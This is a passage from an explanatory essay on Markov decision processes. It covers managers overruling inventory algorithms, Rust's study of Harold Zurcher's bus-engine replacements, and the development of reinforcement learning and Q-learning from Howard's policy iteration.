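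Warren Powell, who has spent much of his career on trucking and logistics problems, goes further in *We Need to Modernize How We Introduce Students to Optimization* (2024), an article for INFORMS. He guarantees that almost nobody who makes daily decisions in a company will have heard of a dynamic program. This is his impression rather than a survey result, and he has his own approach to teach instead. Feinberg and Shwartz were more positive, writing that many business and engineering applications use MDP models. The published record probably also misses some uses, since a firm may have good reason not to publish a method that gives it an advantage.

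### Reasons for the gap

The best-known obstacle is computation. A shop with one product and room for three items has four states, but a shop with ten products and room for 99 of each has 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion. If the products share a delivery charge, the analyst cannot simply split the problem into ten small ones. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Powell points out that actions can be just as unwieldy, since a trucking company that assigns drivers to loads may have to make thousands of linked choices at once.

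Boucherie and van Dijk think that faster computers and approximate methods have removed part of this obstacle. Some methods in their book start from a simple rule and do only one round of policy iteration. For traffic lights, a single round produced a policy with much shorter average waits than a fixed control scheme. Another chapter gives a rule for choosing which ambulance to send to an emergency in the Dutch region of Flevoland, and reports that the rule reduced the share of late arrivals by 13 per cent compared with always sending the closest free ambulance.

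Computation can't be the whole explanation, because managers often use rules that need hardly any. According to Powell, the most popular methods in practice include simple rules with a few adjustable numbers, such as the (s, S) rule for stock. A storekeeper with a reorder point may follow a policy of the form that Scarf proved best without ever having heard of Bellman's equation. It is hard to say whether that counts as an application of MDPs, because storekeepers were using two-bin systems before anyone had the proof, but analysts later helped them choose the levels.

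Missing or unreliable data are another obstacle. Rust considers many real decision problems too fuzzy to model easily. Firms that do use optimisation may base it on poor estimates. Vijay Mehrotra, reviewing a business novel in INFORMS's *The Decision Factory* (2026), complains that almost the entire call-centre industry schedules staff as though its forecasts were far more accurate than they are. This leads to poor service, last-minute changes and overtime. Mehrotra recommends replacing fixed plans with policies that respond to events. An MDP provides such a policy, but its transition probabilities are also estimates and can go out of date.

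The model may also leave out costs that the manager has to bear. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examines 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain whose computer recommended orders. Store managers consistently changed the recommendations, often by bringing orders forward. The study suggests that managers may do this if their incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising cost, or if they think the system is doing badly. Suppose a store is short of staff on Saturdays. Its manager may want Saturday's delivery on Thursday, when somebody is free to unpack it. The early order will look like a mistake in a model that counts only the costs of ordering and holding stock.

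A manager with authority over the orders can act on such objections without persuading the analyst. Most firms still allow this, because managers may have information that the computer doesn't have.

### When managers overrule the computer

An override is difficult to judge from sales records alone. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk about a field experiment, describes store managers who delayed ordering when the system recommended it and rushed to order when it didn't. The researchers regard such behaviour as a sign of bias. An article from the University of Alabama's business school, *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, mentions two explanations from earlier research: people may hate to disappoint customers, or may adjust each order to whatever happened last time. But a manager might also order early for a good reason, such as knowing that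 a road will be closed next week. To distinguish bias from good judgment, researchers need to see what would have happened without the override.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran an experiment at an American auto parts chain, published in 2020 as *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The chain's software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and sales histories. It then recommended removing parts that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space. The company's buyers, who chose the stock for all the stores, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

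For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides of the software in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the overrides were on average 5.77 per cent less profitable than those that ignored them.

The average combines opposite results for new and old products. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for parts new to the market. They lowered it for established parts and parts in decline, which made up most of the stock. The software had little sales history for a new part, but the buyers could ask the manufacturers about early demand. The manufacturers see that demand because they supply the same parts to car dealers while the cars are still under warranty. In interviews, the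 researchers learned that buyers and suppliers had such conversations all the time.

The software was a forecasting tool, and the experiment did not test a policy from an MDP. But like a manager who receives such a policy, the buyers had to decide whether to take an action that a computer proposed. The result suggests that the company should have accepted the buyers' vetoes for new parts and ignored most of their other vetoes.

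*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people could intervene at a different point. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. Their adjustments raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average, compared with leaving the forecast to the algorithm. The benefit varied with a product's profit margin, its age and the size of its supplier. More accurate forecasts did not necessarily lead to higher profits, so the company could not have judged the merchants by forecast accuracy alone.

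The small shop that is about to close shows why this arrangement might work better. With its usual demand, the shop should order nothing in its last month, even if the shelf is empty. But suppose the manager learns that two customers will certainly come. If the manager enters this in the forecast, the solver will recommend ordering two items, which would earn a profit of 6, compared with 1 for ordering one item and 3 for ordering three. A manager who can only overrule the order has to work this out without help, and may order too many.

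In the first experiment, the buyers decided whether to keep a part at all, while in the second an algorithm managed the stock. Because the tasks were different, the two experiments don't prove that changing a forecast is always better than changing a decision. But both found that people helped when they had information the computer lacked.

### Why Howard called it "analysis"

While Howard was teaching an executive seminar at General Electric, a participant asked whether these methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard replied "Of course" and then spent the night wondering how, according to the INFORMS memorial article. According to INFORMS's biography, he took a year to work out how to apply the ideas to real problems, then presented the new discipline at a conference in Boston in 1965.

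Howard considered calling it "decision engineering" but chose "decision analysis" because he thought the word "analysis" would make it clearer to clients that he meant to help them decide. They might have expected an engineer to deliver a finished design. The name keeps the division of labour between analyst and executive that his adviser had insisted on in a textbook.

The new field also dealt with missing data differently. A toymaker can count how often advertising works, but some decisions, such as how to bury nuclear waste, aren't repeated often enough to estimate probabilities that way. Howard came to treat a probability as a statement of what a particular person knows, not as a frequency, so an analyst could get probabilities by questioning people who understood the problem. Howard's colleagues and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held workshops on how to do this with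 less bias. Howard's group also studied whether to seed hurricanes with chemicals to make them less destructive.

Howard continued to work on Markov models and published two volumes on them in 1971. But decision analysts increasingly worked on large, unusual decisions, and found that explaining the best choice to clients did not always lead them to act on it. Myron Tribus, a client at Xerox and a former government official, challenged the consulting firm that Howard and three colleagues had founded in 1981. The firm's analysts came to accept that "clarity of intent is distinct from commitment to action". A board can agree that a factory should close and still do nothing, because the people who would have to close it object. According to the memorial article, commitment in large organisations requires wide participation and the settling of conflicts. Alaska's highway department had similarly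 held years of meetings before issuing its first list of repairs.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

If managers already made the best decisions by experience, an analyst would have little to recommend. Economists began to explore this possibility in the 1980s by using MDPs to describe what people do. The most famous example concerns Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, asked whether Zurcher's decisions to replace engines matched the solution of an MDP. In *Markov Decision Processes*, QuantEcon, a project that publishes economics teaching materials, credits the study with starting a field of research.

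Rust deliberately picked one person and one kind of machine. Zurcher had more than 20 years of experience to learn from, and his job gave him a reason to decide well. He gave Rust about ten years of maintenance records for 162 buses. They listed each bus's mileage every month and every part the workshop had repaired or replaced. Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest buses.

On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after about five years and just over 200,000 miles, but he replaced one after 82,400 miles and another after 387,300. A simple MDP in which mileage is the only state variable would recommend a threshold policy, which means replacing every engine once it reaches a set mileage. No single threshold could produce such a wide range.

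Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher knew things the records didn't show. A driver might have reported that a bus was running well, or every bay in the workshop might have been full. Rust represented these facts as random amounts added to the value of keeping the engine and the value of replacing it. Zurcher saw both amounts before he decided, but Rust knew only how they were distributed.

Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, c(x) the extra monthly running cost of an engine with that mileage, and C the cost of replacing it. The running cost includes the customers Zurcher expected to lose through breakdowns. Without the random amounts, the scores for the two actions are

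keep: K(x) = −c(x) + β · E[V | keep]

replace: R = −C + β · E[V | replace]

where E[V | keep] and E[V | replace] are the expected values of the bus next month after each action. With the distribution that Rust chose for the random amounts, the chance that Zurcher replaces the engine is

P(replace | x) = e^R / (e^R + e^K(x))

If the scores are equal, the chance of replacement is one half. If keeping scores 2.6 more than replacing, the chance is about 7 per cent, roughly what Rust estimated per month for a 1975 bus with 450,000 miles on its engine. One unit of score is worth about $750 for these buses, so even at that mileage, keeping the engine was better by about $1,900 in a typical month. In the model, Zurcher replaced such an engine only when other factors outweighed that advantage.

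### From decisions back to costs

An analyst normally starts with the costs and computes the best decisions. Rust had the decisions and wanted the costs, so he called his task the "inverse" problem. He first used the mileage records to estimate how far buses travelled in a month. He then used a computer to search for the values of C and c(x) that made Zurcher's actual decisions most probable. For each set of trial values, the computer solved the resulting MDP, calculated how probable those decisions would be under its solution, and adjusted the values for the next trial.

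Rust divided mileage into 90 bands, which gave the MDP 90 states. His IBM personal computer took about a minute to solve it once, and around four minutes to test each set of costs on the full data. The computer used a version of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated correction. QuantEcon shows that Howard's policy iteration is also Newton's method, applied to the optimality equation.

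Rust could infer the costs from the decisions only relative to the random amounts. To convert them into dollars, he used the actual bill for a new engine, which was $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for those bought in 1975. He estimated that Zurcher believed every 5,000 miles on an engine added $3.75 to a newer bus's monthly costs but only $1.70 to a 1975 bus's. This could explain why Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner, even though those engines cost about 25 per cent more.

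The explanation is partly circular, because Rust had inferred the faster rise in costs from the earlier replacements. He had no records of running costs or unexpected breakdowns to check this inference against. An analyst who wanted to give Zurcher a policy would also have needed those figures, and the company's detailed maintenance diaries didn't contain them.

The model fitted reasonably well. For the 1975 buses, it predicted an average of 287,892 miles at replacement, and the actual average was 257,336. The difference is less than half the standard deviation of the actual mileages. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of how the chance of replacement might change with mileage, and asked which best described his behaviour. Zurcher chose the ones that levelled off at 7 or 8 per cent a month after 350,000 miles, and said that maintenance costs rose very slowly. His answers are useful evidence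 because they don't come from the same records.

Some of the assumptions were shakier. The model treats mileage as outside anyone's control, but the company moved its older buses to charter trips and quiet routes, which reduced their wear. Rust also assumed that, once mileage was taken into account, the unrecorded facts in one month did not help predict those in the next. His own test contradicted this for the newer buses, but not for the 1975 ones.

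Rust tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all by comparing the model with a short-sighted version, in which β is zero and Zurcher replaces an engine only to save money that month. If Zurcher had been short-sighted, evidence at least this strong against it would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time for the newer buses and 5 per cent for the 1975 ones. Pooling all the buses gave a much stronger result, but Rust had already found that the two groups had different costs. His conclusion that the data "clearly reject" short-sightedness is therefore a little too strong. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication, corrected discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data and got essentially the same probabilities.

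### Animals that plan

Behavioural ecologists have used dynamic programming to describe animals since the 1980s. In a typical model, a small bird in winter must eat enough each day to survive the night. Its state is its fat reserves and the time of day, and it can feed in an exposed place with plenty of food or a sheltered place with little. The reward is survival until spring, or the number of offspring. The best policy may be to risk the exposed place only when reserves are low. Biologists assume that natural selection favoured birds whose habits came close to this policy, without the birds solving any equation. They also take the reward from evolutionary theory before looking at the bird's choices, so the prediction is easier to refute than if they had fitted the reward to those choices.

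### Deciding "as if"

Economists often make a similarly modest claim about people. Milton Friedman compared them to an expert billiards player who has never learned the mathematics of colliding balls but plays as if he knew it. On this view, the model requires only that Zurcher decided as if he had solved an MDP.

A good fit can support this claim but cannot show that Zurcher calculated anything. He might have had a habit of replacing the whole engine whenever a major part failed on a bus with high mileage. If major failures were about equally likely every month, the chance of replacement would then be low for newer engines and level off for older ones, much like the curves he picked out. He could have learned this habit from another mechanic, or from years of seeing which engines came back to the workshop. Rust later described unlimited rationality as an "empirically untenable" assumption,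 and argued that dynamic programming could improve decisions precisely if economists gave up that assumption.

Decisions alone also cannot identify the rewards. Suppose a visitor to the workshop in the first example knows what the machine earns and how fast it wears, but not what an overhaul costs, and sees the foreman overhaul the machine every time it is worn. If the foreman is maximising the long-run average, the visitor can infer that an overhaul loses no more than 140, since otherwise running the worn machine would be better. But the visitor cannot tell whether the loss is 20 or 130, because both would lead to the same behaviour.

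Inferring a manager's rewards from decisions is even harder when the observer doesn't know how far ahead the manager looks. A far-sighted manager scores each action by this month's reward plus its expected future value. A manager who ignores the future, but whose reward this month for each action equals that whole score, will make the same choice in every state. Rust acknowledged in a footnote that nobody can infer the discount factor from the decisions without some prior knowledge of the rewards.

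His results show this happening. The table compares the far-sighted and short-sighted models, each with the costs that suit it best. The figures show how many times more probable Zurcher's decisions are under the far-sighted model than under the short-sighted one.

| Permitted shape of the running-cost curve | 1975 buses | Newer buses |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Quadratic | 1.4 | 1.2 |
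| Cubic | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Any shape | 1 | 1 |

The far-sighted model fits clearly better if costs must rise in a straight line. Its advantage is far larger with a hyperbola, which Rust also tried and which climbs steeply at the highest mileages. But the advantage almost disappears with the more flexible quadratic and cubic curves, and when costs can take any shape, the two models fit equally well.

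Rust still had a good reason to prefer the far-sighted model. If running costs rise linearly with mileage, a short-sighted Zurcher would have had to believe that a 1975 bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost about $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with about $100 for a far-sighted Zurcher. The lower figure is more plausible to anyone who knows buses, but that knowledge comes from outside the record of decisions.

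The two models also predict different responses to a change in engine prices. After a price rise, a short-sighted manager would replace far fewer engines, while a far-sighted one would cut back less, because a new engine keeps saving money for years. A large price rise in Madison could have shown which model was better, but engine prices hardly moved during the years Rust studied, and at the actual price both models predicted the same number of replacements.

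## How did reinforcement learning turn the solver into an agent?

Howard's solver needed an analyst to supply the transition probabilities. From the late 1970s, a few computer scientists developed programs that start without these probabilities and learn by acting, with only a reward to show how well they are doing. By the end of the 1980s, they had connected these programs to Markov decision processes (MDPs) and had a method that could find the best policy without anyone supplying the numbers in Bellman's optimality equation.

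### Two lines of research

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes two lines of research that developed separately for decades. One was optimal control, the engineering problem of steering a system to maximise or minimise some measure over time. This work included Bellman's dynamic programming and Howard's policy iteration, and mostly did not involve learning.

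The other line began with psychologists who studied how animals learn by trial and error. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Computer pioneers later tried to build machines on this principle. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" that would fill gaps in its instructions with random choices, keep them after a pleasure signal and cancel them after a pain signal. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each position had its own box, with a different colour of bead for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random to choose the move, and after the game added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result.

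Few researchers followed this up. In the 1960s and 1970s, most work on learning machines turned to what is now called supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer for each example. A reward gives less information, because it measures how well an action turned out but does not show whether another action would have been better.

Sutton and Barto aren't sure why the two lines stayed apart for so long, but they think the main cause was that the researchers worked in different disciplines with different aims. Dynamic programming also looked unsuited to learning. People saw it as an offline calculation, completed before anyone acts, and it depended on an accurate model. In its simplest form it also runs backwards. The foreman with the worn machine started from the last week and worked towards the present, but a learner has to experience the weeks in order.

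The separation was never complete. Sutton and Barto think that some of Bellman and Dreyfus's work from 1959 might now count as a learning method. Riordon's doctoral thesis on control (1967) derived an adaptive controller for Markov processes whose dynamics are initially unknown. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, cites a 1969 paper by John Andreae as the earliest known discussion of reinforcement learning in terms of MDPs. Andreae had built a trial-and-error learning system called STeLLA, but his work was not widely known and had little influence.

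### Witten and Werbos

Ian Witten, whose research grew out of Andreae's, published an adaptive controller for MDPs in 1977. It contains what Sutton and Barto believe is the first published *temporal-difference* rule, which corrects an estimate by comparing it with a later one. Suppose a shopkeeper predicts on Monday that the week will bring in 500, and on Tuesday, after a busy morning, raises the prediction to 550. The shopkeeper can conclude before the week ends that Monday's prediction was probably too low.

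Arthur Samuel had used this idea in a draughts program in the 1950s. Witten added the MDP and brought both lines of research together in one paper. But Sutton and Barto didn't come across the paper until 1981, when they were finishing their own learning method.

Barto, Sutton and Watkins write in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that Paul Werbos was the first person they knew of to propose temporal-difference methods as a form of dynamic programming, in 1977. Werbos called them "heuristic dynamic programming". In 1987 he argued that researchers on dynamic programming and on learning should work more closely together, and that dynamic programming could help explain how the brain works.

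### A system that "wants something"

Sutton and Barto had started from an idea about the brain. Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, thought that nerve cells might be hedonists, each trying to get more pleasure and less pain. He believed that intelligence came from trying to maximise something, whereas many biologists described living things as systems that keep their condition steady, like a thermostat. In a 2025 interview, *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Sutton recalls Klopf's disappointment that machine learning had "lost the idea of agents that could learn" and become pattern recognition.

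The Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's idea had merit. Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton became his first doctoral student. They write in the preface to their textbook that in 1979 they noticed how little attention researchers had paid to the simplest part of the idea, a learning system that "wants something", meaning it adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal from its environment.

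Reinforcement learning changed the role of reward. In Howard's example, the toymaker wanted money, and the solver did arithmetic with the amounts. In Sutton and Barto's account, the learning system itself has the goal, and the reward defines that goal.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's best-known early program, written with Charles Anderson and published in 1983, learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. It received a signal only when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track, which could be many steps after the push that caused the failure. The program therefore had two parts. One chose the pushes, and the other, the *critic*, learned from the failures to estimate how well things were going at each step. The first part could then learn from the critic's estimates instead of waiting for a failure. Later researchers called this arrangement *actor-critic*.

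### A book in the company library

The program worked, but nobody had explained why in terms of an established theory. In *Turing Award 2025*, a recollection written after Barto and Sutton won that prize, Chris Watkins describes how he found one. He had left Cambridge without finishing a doctorate and was working for Philips in England. At a workshop in California in 1987, he interrupted a speaker to ask whether anyone had worked on animal learning, and was told that it had "all been done". Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some papers, including the one on pole balancing.

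Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home and then looked for a theory in the company library. In the small, slightly outdated collection he found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus's 1962 book. It taught him about MDPs, but its methods did not look like learning, because Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins wondered what would happen if a "small animal or agent were living inside an MDP" and did not know its structure. It would see one state at a time, choose an action, receive a reward and move to the next state. Could it still learn the best policy, and how much would it have to remember?

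Behavioural ecologists were using dynamic programming to calculate the best policies for animals. In the abstract of his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), Watkins asked how animals might learn such policies for themselves. He thought it implausible that animals carried out the usual calculations, but the work could be organised in other ways. In one of these, an animal learns the value of each action directly, without needing a model of its environment or having to remember events for long.

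### One observed week in place of an average

Later in 1989, Barto, Sutton and Watkins explained the connection in a joint paper. They wrote that dynamic programming is not a learning method, because it relies on complete prior knowledge of the problem. A learner can still use its equations, however. For a fixed policy with discounting, the value of each state satisfies

V(x) = r(x) + β Σ p(y | x) · V(y)

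where r(x) and p(y | x) are the expected reward and the transition probabilities under that policy. A learner who knows neither can follow the policy for one week and observe a reward R and a next state y. The quantity R + β · V(y) is then a sample of the right-hand side. It is a rough sample, because another week might have turned out differently, so the learner moves its estimate only part of the way towards it:

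V(x) ← V(x) + α [ R + β · V(y) − V(x) ]

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the *step size*. As Barto and colleagues put it, the real system now serves as the model. The rule performs Howard's evaluation step using experience, and the critic in the pole-balancing program had been using a very similar rule.

Howard's improvement step is harder to do this way, because the solver needs the transition probabilities to score an action. A toymaker who has learned that a successful toy is worth 22 and a failed one 12 cannot tell whether advertising pays without knowing how much it improves the chance of success.

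Watkins's method, *Q-learning*, avoids this problem by learning the scores themselves. Start from the optimality equation

V(x) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + β Σ p(y | x, a) · V(y) ]

and write Q(x, a) for the expression in brackets. This is the total reward expected from taking action a in state x now and acting in the best way afterwards. The value of a state is then the largest of its Q-values, so V(y) can be replaced by the maximum of Q(y, b) over the actions b available in state y:

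Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β Σ p(y | x, a) · max over b of Q(y, b)

The maximum used to stand outside the average, and now it stands inside. This matters because a learner can try only one action in a given week, and so cannot observe everything that the original equation compares. In the new equation, the right-hand side is an average over what may happen after one action. One observed step provides a sample of it, R + β · max over b of Q(y, b), and the learner moves its estimate towards that sample as before:

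Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ R + β · max over b of Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) ]

This rule uses no transition probabilities. The learner stores one number for each action in each state, and its policy is to take the action whose number is currently highest.

### The toymaker's first four weeks

Suppose the toymaker starts without Howard's probabilities and sets all four estimates to 0, with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first week the toy is successful and the toymaker advertises, which earns 4, and the toy stays successful. Every estimate for next week is still 0, so the sample is 4 and the estimate for advertising a successful toy rises by a tenth of that, to 0.4.

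The same thing happens in the second week. The sample is now 4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 4.36, because the best estimate for a successful toy has risen from 0 to 0.4. The new estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 × (4.36 − 0.4) = 0.796. In the third week the toymaker advertises again but the toy fails, and in the fourth the toymaker pays for research.

| Week | Toy | Action | Earned | Toy next week | New estimate for that action |
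|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Successful | Advertising | 4 | Successful | 0.4 |
| 2 | Successful | Advertising | 4 | Successful | 0.796 |
| 3 | Successful | Advertising | 4 | Failed | 1.116 |
| 4 | Failed | Research | −5 | Successful | −0.400 |

The correct values, calculated from Howard's probabilities, are about 22.2 for advertising and 21.5 for not advertising, and 12.3 for research and 11.6 for no research. The estimates after four weeks are far from these. A toymaker who followed them would also choose the wrong action for a failed toy, because research has an estimate of −0.4 and no research still has its original 0. The estimate for research includes its full cost but very little of the benefit of the successful toy that came from it. It will include more of that benefit only as the estimates for a successful toy rise, over many more weeks.

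The first few results can also mislead a toymaker who always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the toymaker had not advertised in the first week, the reward of 6 would have raised the estimate for not advertising to 0.6. The estimate for advertising would still be 0, so the toymaker would almost certainly never try it. At best this toymaker would do research but never advertise, which earns an average of about 1.42 a week instead of 2.

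### When the estimates become correct

Watkins's thesis included a proof that Q-learning works, which he later described as a sketch. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out that it did not establish convergence with probability 1. The two of them published a complete proof in 1992. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the learner keeps a separate number for each action in each state and meets two further conditions:

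- It never stops trying any action in any state.
- The step sizes for each action in each state shrink, but not too fast. Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimates can recover from any starting point, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that random variation eventually averages out.

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, call the first condition weak, because any method that solves the problem without a model would have to meet it. The simplest way to meet it is to usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the second condition, but the toymaker's constant 0.1 does not. With that step size, even if the values of next week's toys were exactly right, the estimate for advertising would keep fluctuating by about 0.8 around its correct value.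 Advertising is better by only 0.67, so the toymaker would often switch to the wrong policy and back.

Convergence in the long run is also a weak guarantee for a business. Suppose the toymaker knew the values of next week's toys and only had to compare the two actions for a successful toy. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would still take almost 300 weeks of each action, or more than ten years in total. An analyst estimating both chances of success would need about as much data, but could use the company's existing records. A learner has to collect the data by taking both actions, including the worse one.

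Watkins now says that reinforcement learning provides only half of an algorithm, and that the other half is controlling exploration, or how often to try actions that do not look best. He teaches this with a learner that has to find a target in a 500-by-500 grid. Partway through, the learner keeps to habitual paths that are clearly not the best. Setting its initial estimates too high would make it try everything, which works in a small grid but takes far too long in a large one.

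### Dyna brings the model back

Q-learning uses each observation once and then discards it. A program called Dyna gets more out of the same experience by learning a model of the world while it acts and using the model to generate imaginary steps. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Sutton's 1990 test of Dyna on a maze of 54 squares, some of them blocked. The program started with no information about the layout and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other move.

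Sutton tested the program with 0, 10 or 100 imaginary steps for every real one. Without imaginary steps, the program learned the right move for only about one more square on each trip through the maze, counting back from the goal. With 100, it usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Sutton used the same learning rule for real and imaginary steps, so he could treat planning as learning from imagined experience. The version he tested here approximated Howard's policy iteration, changing both the evaluation and the policy a little at every step.

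A learned model can become outdated. In a second test, Sutton blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The version based on policy iteration got almost no further reward, while versions based on Q-learning found the new route after about 800 steps. In a third test, he opened a shortcut and left the old route in place. Only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a while found the shortcut, but the bonus made it earn slightly less than the others while the routes stayed the same.

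Sutton acknowledges that these problems were very small. Imaginary steps also cannot add information about the world, so even with Dyna the toymaker would still need hundreds of weeks to compare two actions. But Dyna changed when planning happened. It built its own model and planned with it between actions, revising the model and the plan as it went.

### The case to the control engineers

In 1991 Sutton, Barto and Williams presented reinforcement learning to a conference of control engineers. Most adaptive controllers of the time kept a system close to a path or level chosen in advance. This suits a thermostat, but the designer of a walking robot may not know how its legs should move. It is easier to specify an objective, such as moving forward without falling over or damaging the machine, and leave the controller to find the movements.

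Before Q-learning, engineers had methods for acting in an MDP with unknown probabilities, a problem Riordon had treated in 1967. Most of these methods were *indirect*, meaning the controller estimates the probabilities from what it observes, solves the estimated MDP by dynamic programming, and solves it again as the estimates change. Sutton and colleagues presented Q-learning as a *direct* method, which improves the policy without estimating a model.

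The main advantage claimed for Q-learning was less computation at each step. A Q-learning update takes two multiplications and a comparison of the actions available in the next state, while a round of policy iteration with 1,000 states takes about 300 million multiplications. Q-learning needs far more steps, but a controller that must act every tenth of a second may have time for only a small calculation between actions.

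Q-learning still had to store a number for every action in every state, so it remained subject to Bellman's curse of dimensionality. Sutton and colleagues suggested replacing this table with a formula or a neural network, which could estimate values for states that the controller had never visited. This had worked in several simulations, but nobody knew whether the proof of convergence would still apply. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon combined a temporal-difference rule with a neural network to learn backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ possible positions. It played far better than earlier programs, and Sutton and Barto credit its success with drawing more attention to the field.

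### How the controller became an agent

The papers that joined learning to dynamic programming used different names for the thing that learns. Watkins wrote of an animal in his abstract, and the joint paper of 1989 used "decision maker". Sutton mostly wrote "system" in 1990, and Sutton, Barto and Williams wrote "controller" for their audience of engineers. Watkins and Sutton both use "agent" when they recall the 1970s and 1980s, but they were speaking in or after 2025 and may have been using the later word. "Agent" was in use by 1991, when Long-Ji Lin published a paper on "self-improving reactive agents".

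In their textbook, Sutton and Barto settled on the terms *agent*, *environment* and *action*. A footnote in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that engineers would say "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal", but that Sutton and Barto chose their terms because they are "meaningful to a wider audience". The footnote gives no technical reason, and the equations would be the same with either set of terms.

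The chapter defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if the agent understands it perfectly. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually part of its environment, and so is whatever calculates its reward, even when the calculation happens inside the robot's body. For a program that ran the toymaker's business, the environment would include the customers, the workshop and the accounts that record each week's profit.

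Howard's students brought decision theory into artificial intelligence by another route. In the 1980s David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and others adapted tools that decision analysts had developed to help people decide, so that computers could reason under uncertainty. Most researchers were then building systems based on logic, and the memorial article from INFORMS says that people considered this work countercultural. The article credits the group with helping to make probability and decision theory central to the field, but Horvitz co-wrote it, so this is partly an assessment of his own influence. It adds that reinforcement learning builds directly on Bellman's work and on Howard's policy iteration. That is true of the mathematics, although Watkins came to the subject through an old library book and an interest in animals.

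By 2025 the vocabulary of agents was standard. That March, the computing society ACM (2025) announced that Barto and Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award. The announcement describes artificial intelligence as the construction of agents, "entities that perceive and act". It says that standard MDP theory assumes everything about the MDP is "known to the agent", whereas reinforcement learning allows the environment and the rewards to be unknown.

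ACM's sentence is misleading as a description of Howard's setting, because there the analyst had to know the MDP. The sentence describes a single agent, while Howard's setting had an analyst, a solver and a toymaker.

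## What exactly changed when the solver was called an agent?

Howard's toymaker needed an analyst to supply the model and a solver to do the arithmetic, and then decided whether to act on the result. In reinforcement learning, one agent may learn about its environment, work out a policy and carry it out. Much of the remaining work falls to the *designer*, who chooses the agent's reward, training and permitted actions. The table compares a typical planning tool of about 1960 with a typical learning agent, though every row has exceptions.

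| Question | Planning tool | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model? | The analyst | Perhaps nobody, or the designer of a simulator, or the agent itself |
| When does the computing happen? | Before anyone acts | During training, and often between actions |
| Who acts? | The manager, or staff under the manager's orders | The agent |
| What is a policy? | Advice to the manager | The agent's behaviour |
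| Who bears the cost of trying bad actions? | Nobody, since the solver tries them only on paper | The owner of the business, unless the agent trains in a simulator |
| Who can stop the process? | The manager, by ignoring the advice | Whoever can switch the agent off |
| What is the reward? | The manager's profit, or cost with a minus sign | A number that the designer chooses |

### Where the model went

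A Q-learning program doesn't need transition probabilities, but somebody nearby often has them. Researchers who train a program on a simulated business must write code that produces next week's state. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, complains that reinforcement learning researchers leave this code out when they state the problem. For a small shop, the code could be

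next month's stock = max(0, stock + order − demand)

together with a way of drawing the demand at random, so that customers ask for no items, one or two with the right frequencies. This is the same information as the analyst's transition probabilities. The model now sits in the simulator, where the learning program can sample from it but not read it.

This roundabout arrangement is useful because the simulator has to produce only one outcome at a time, while a solver using the optimality equation needs the probability of every next state after every action. Powell thinks these full tables of probabilities can almost never be computed in practice.

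Timing does not separate the two readings cleanly either. Howard's solver finishes before the first week, while a Q-learning program makes a small correction every week. But a controller that uses *model predictive control* also computes between actions, without having to learn anything. It plans several periods ahead with a known model, carries out the first step, and plans again from the system's new state. Conversely, a program can learn from millions of simulated weeks before anyone uses it.

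### Who pays and who can stop

Howard calculated that the toymaker would earn an average profit of 2 a week by following the whole policy. A toymaker who paid for research but refused to advertise would earn only about 1.42. An agent's policy is what the agent does, so the agent cannot depart from it the way the toymaker could depart from Howard's advice.

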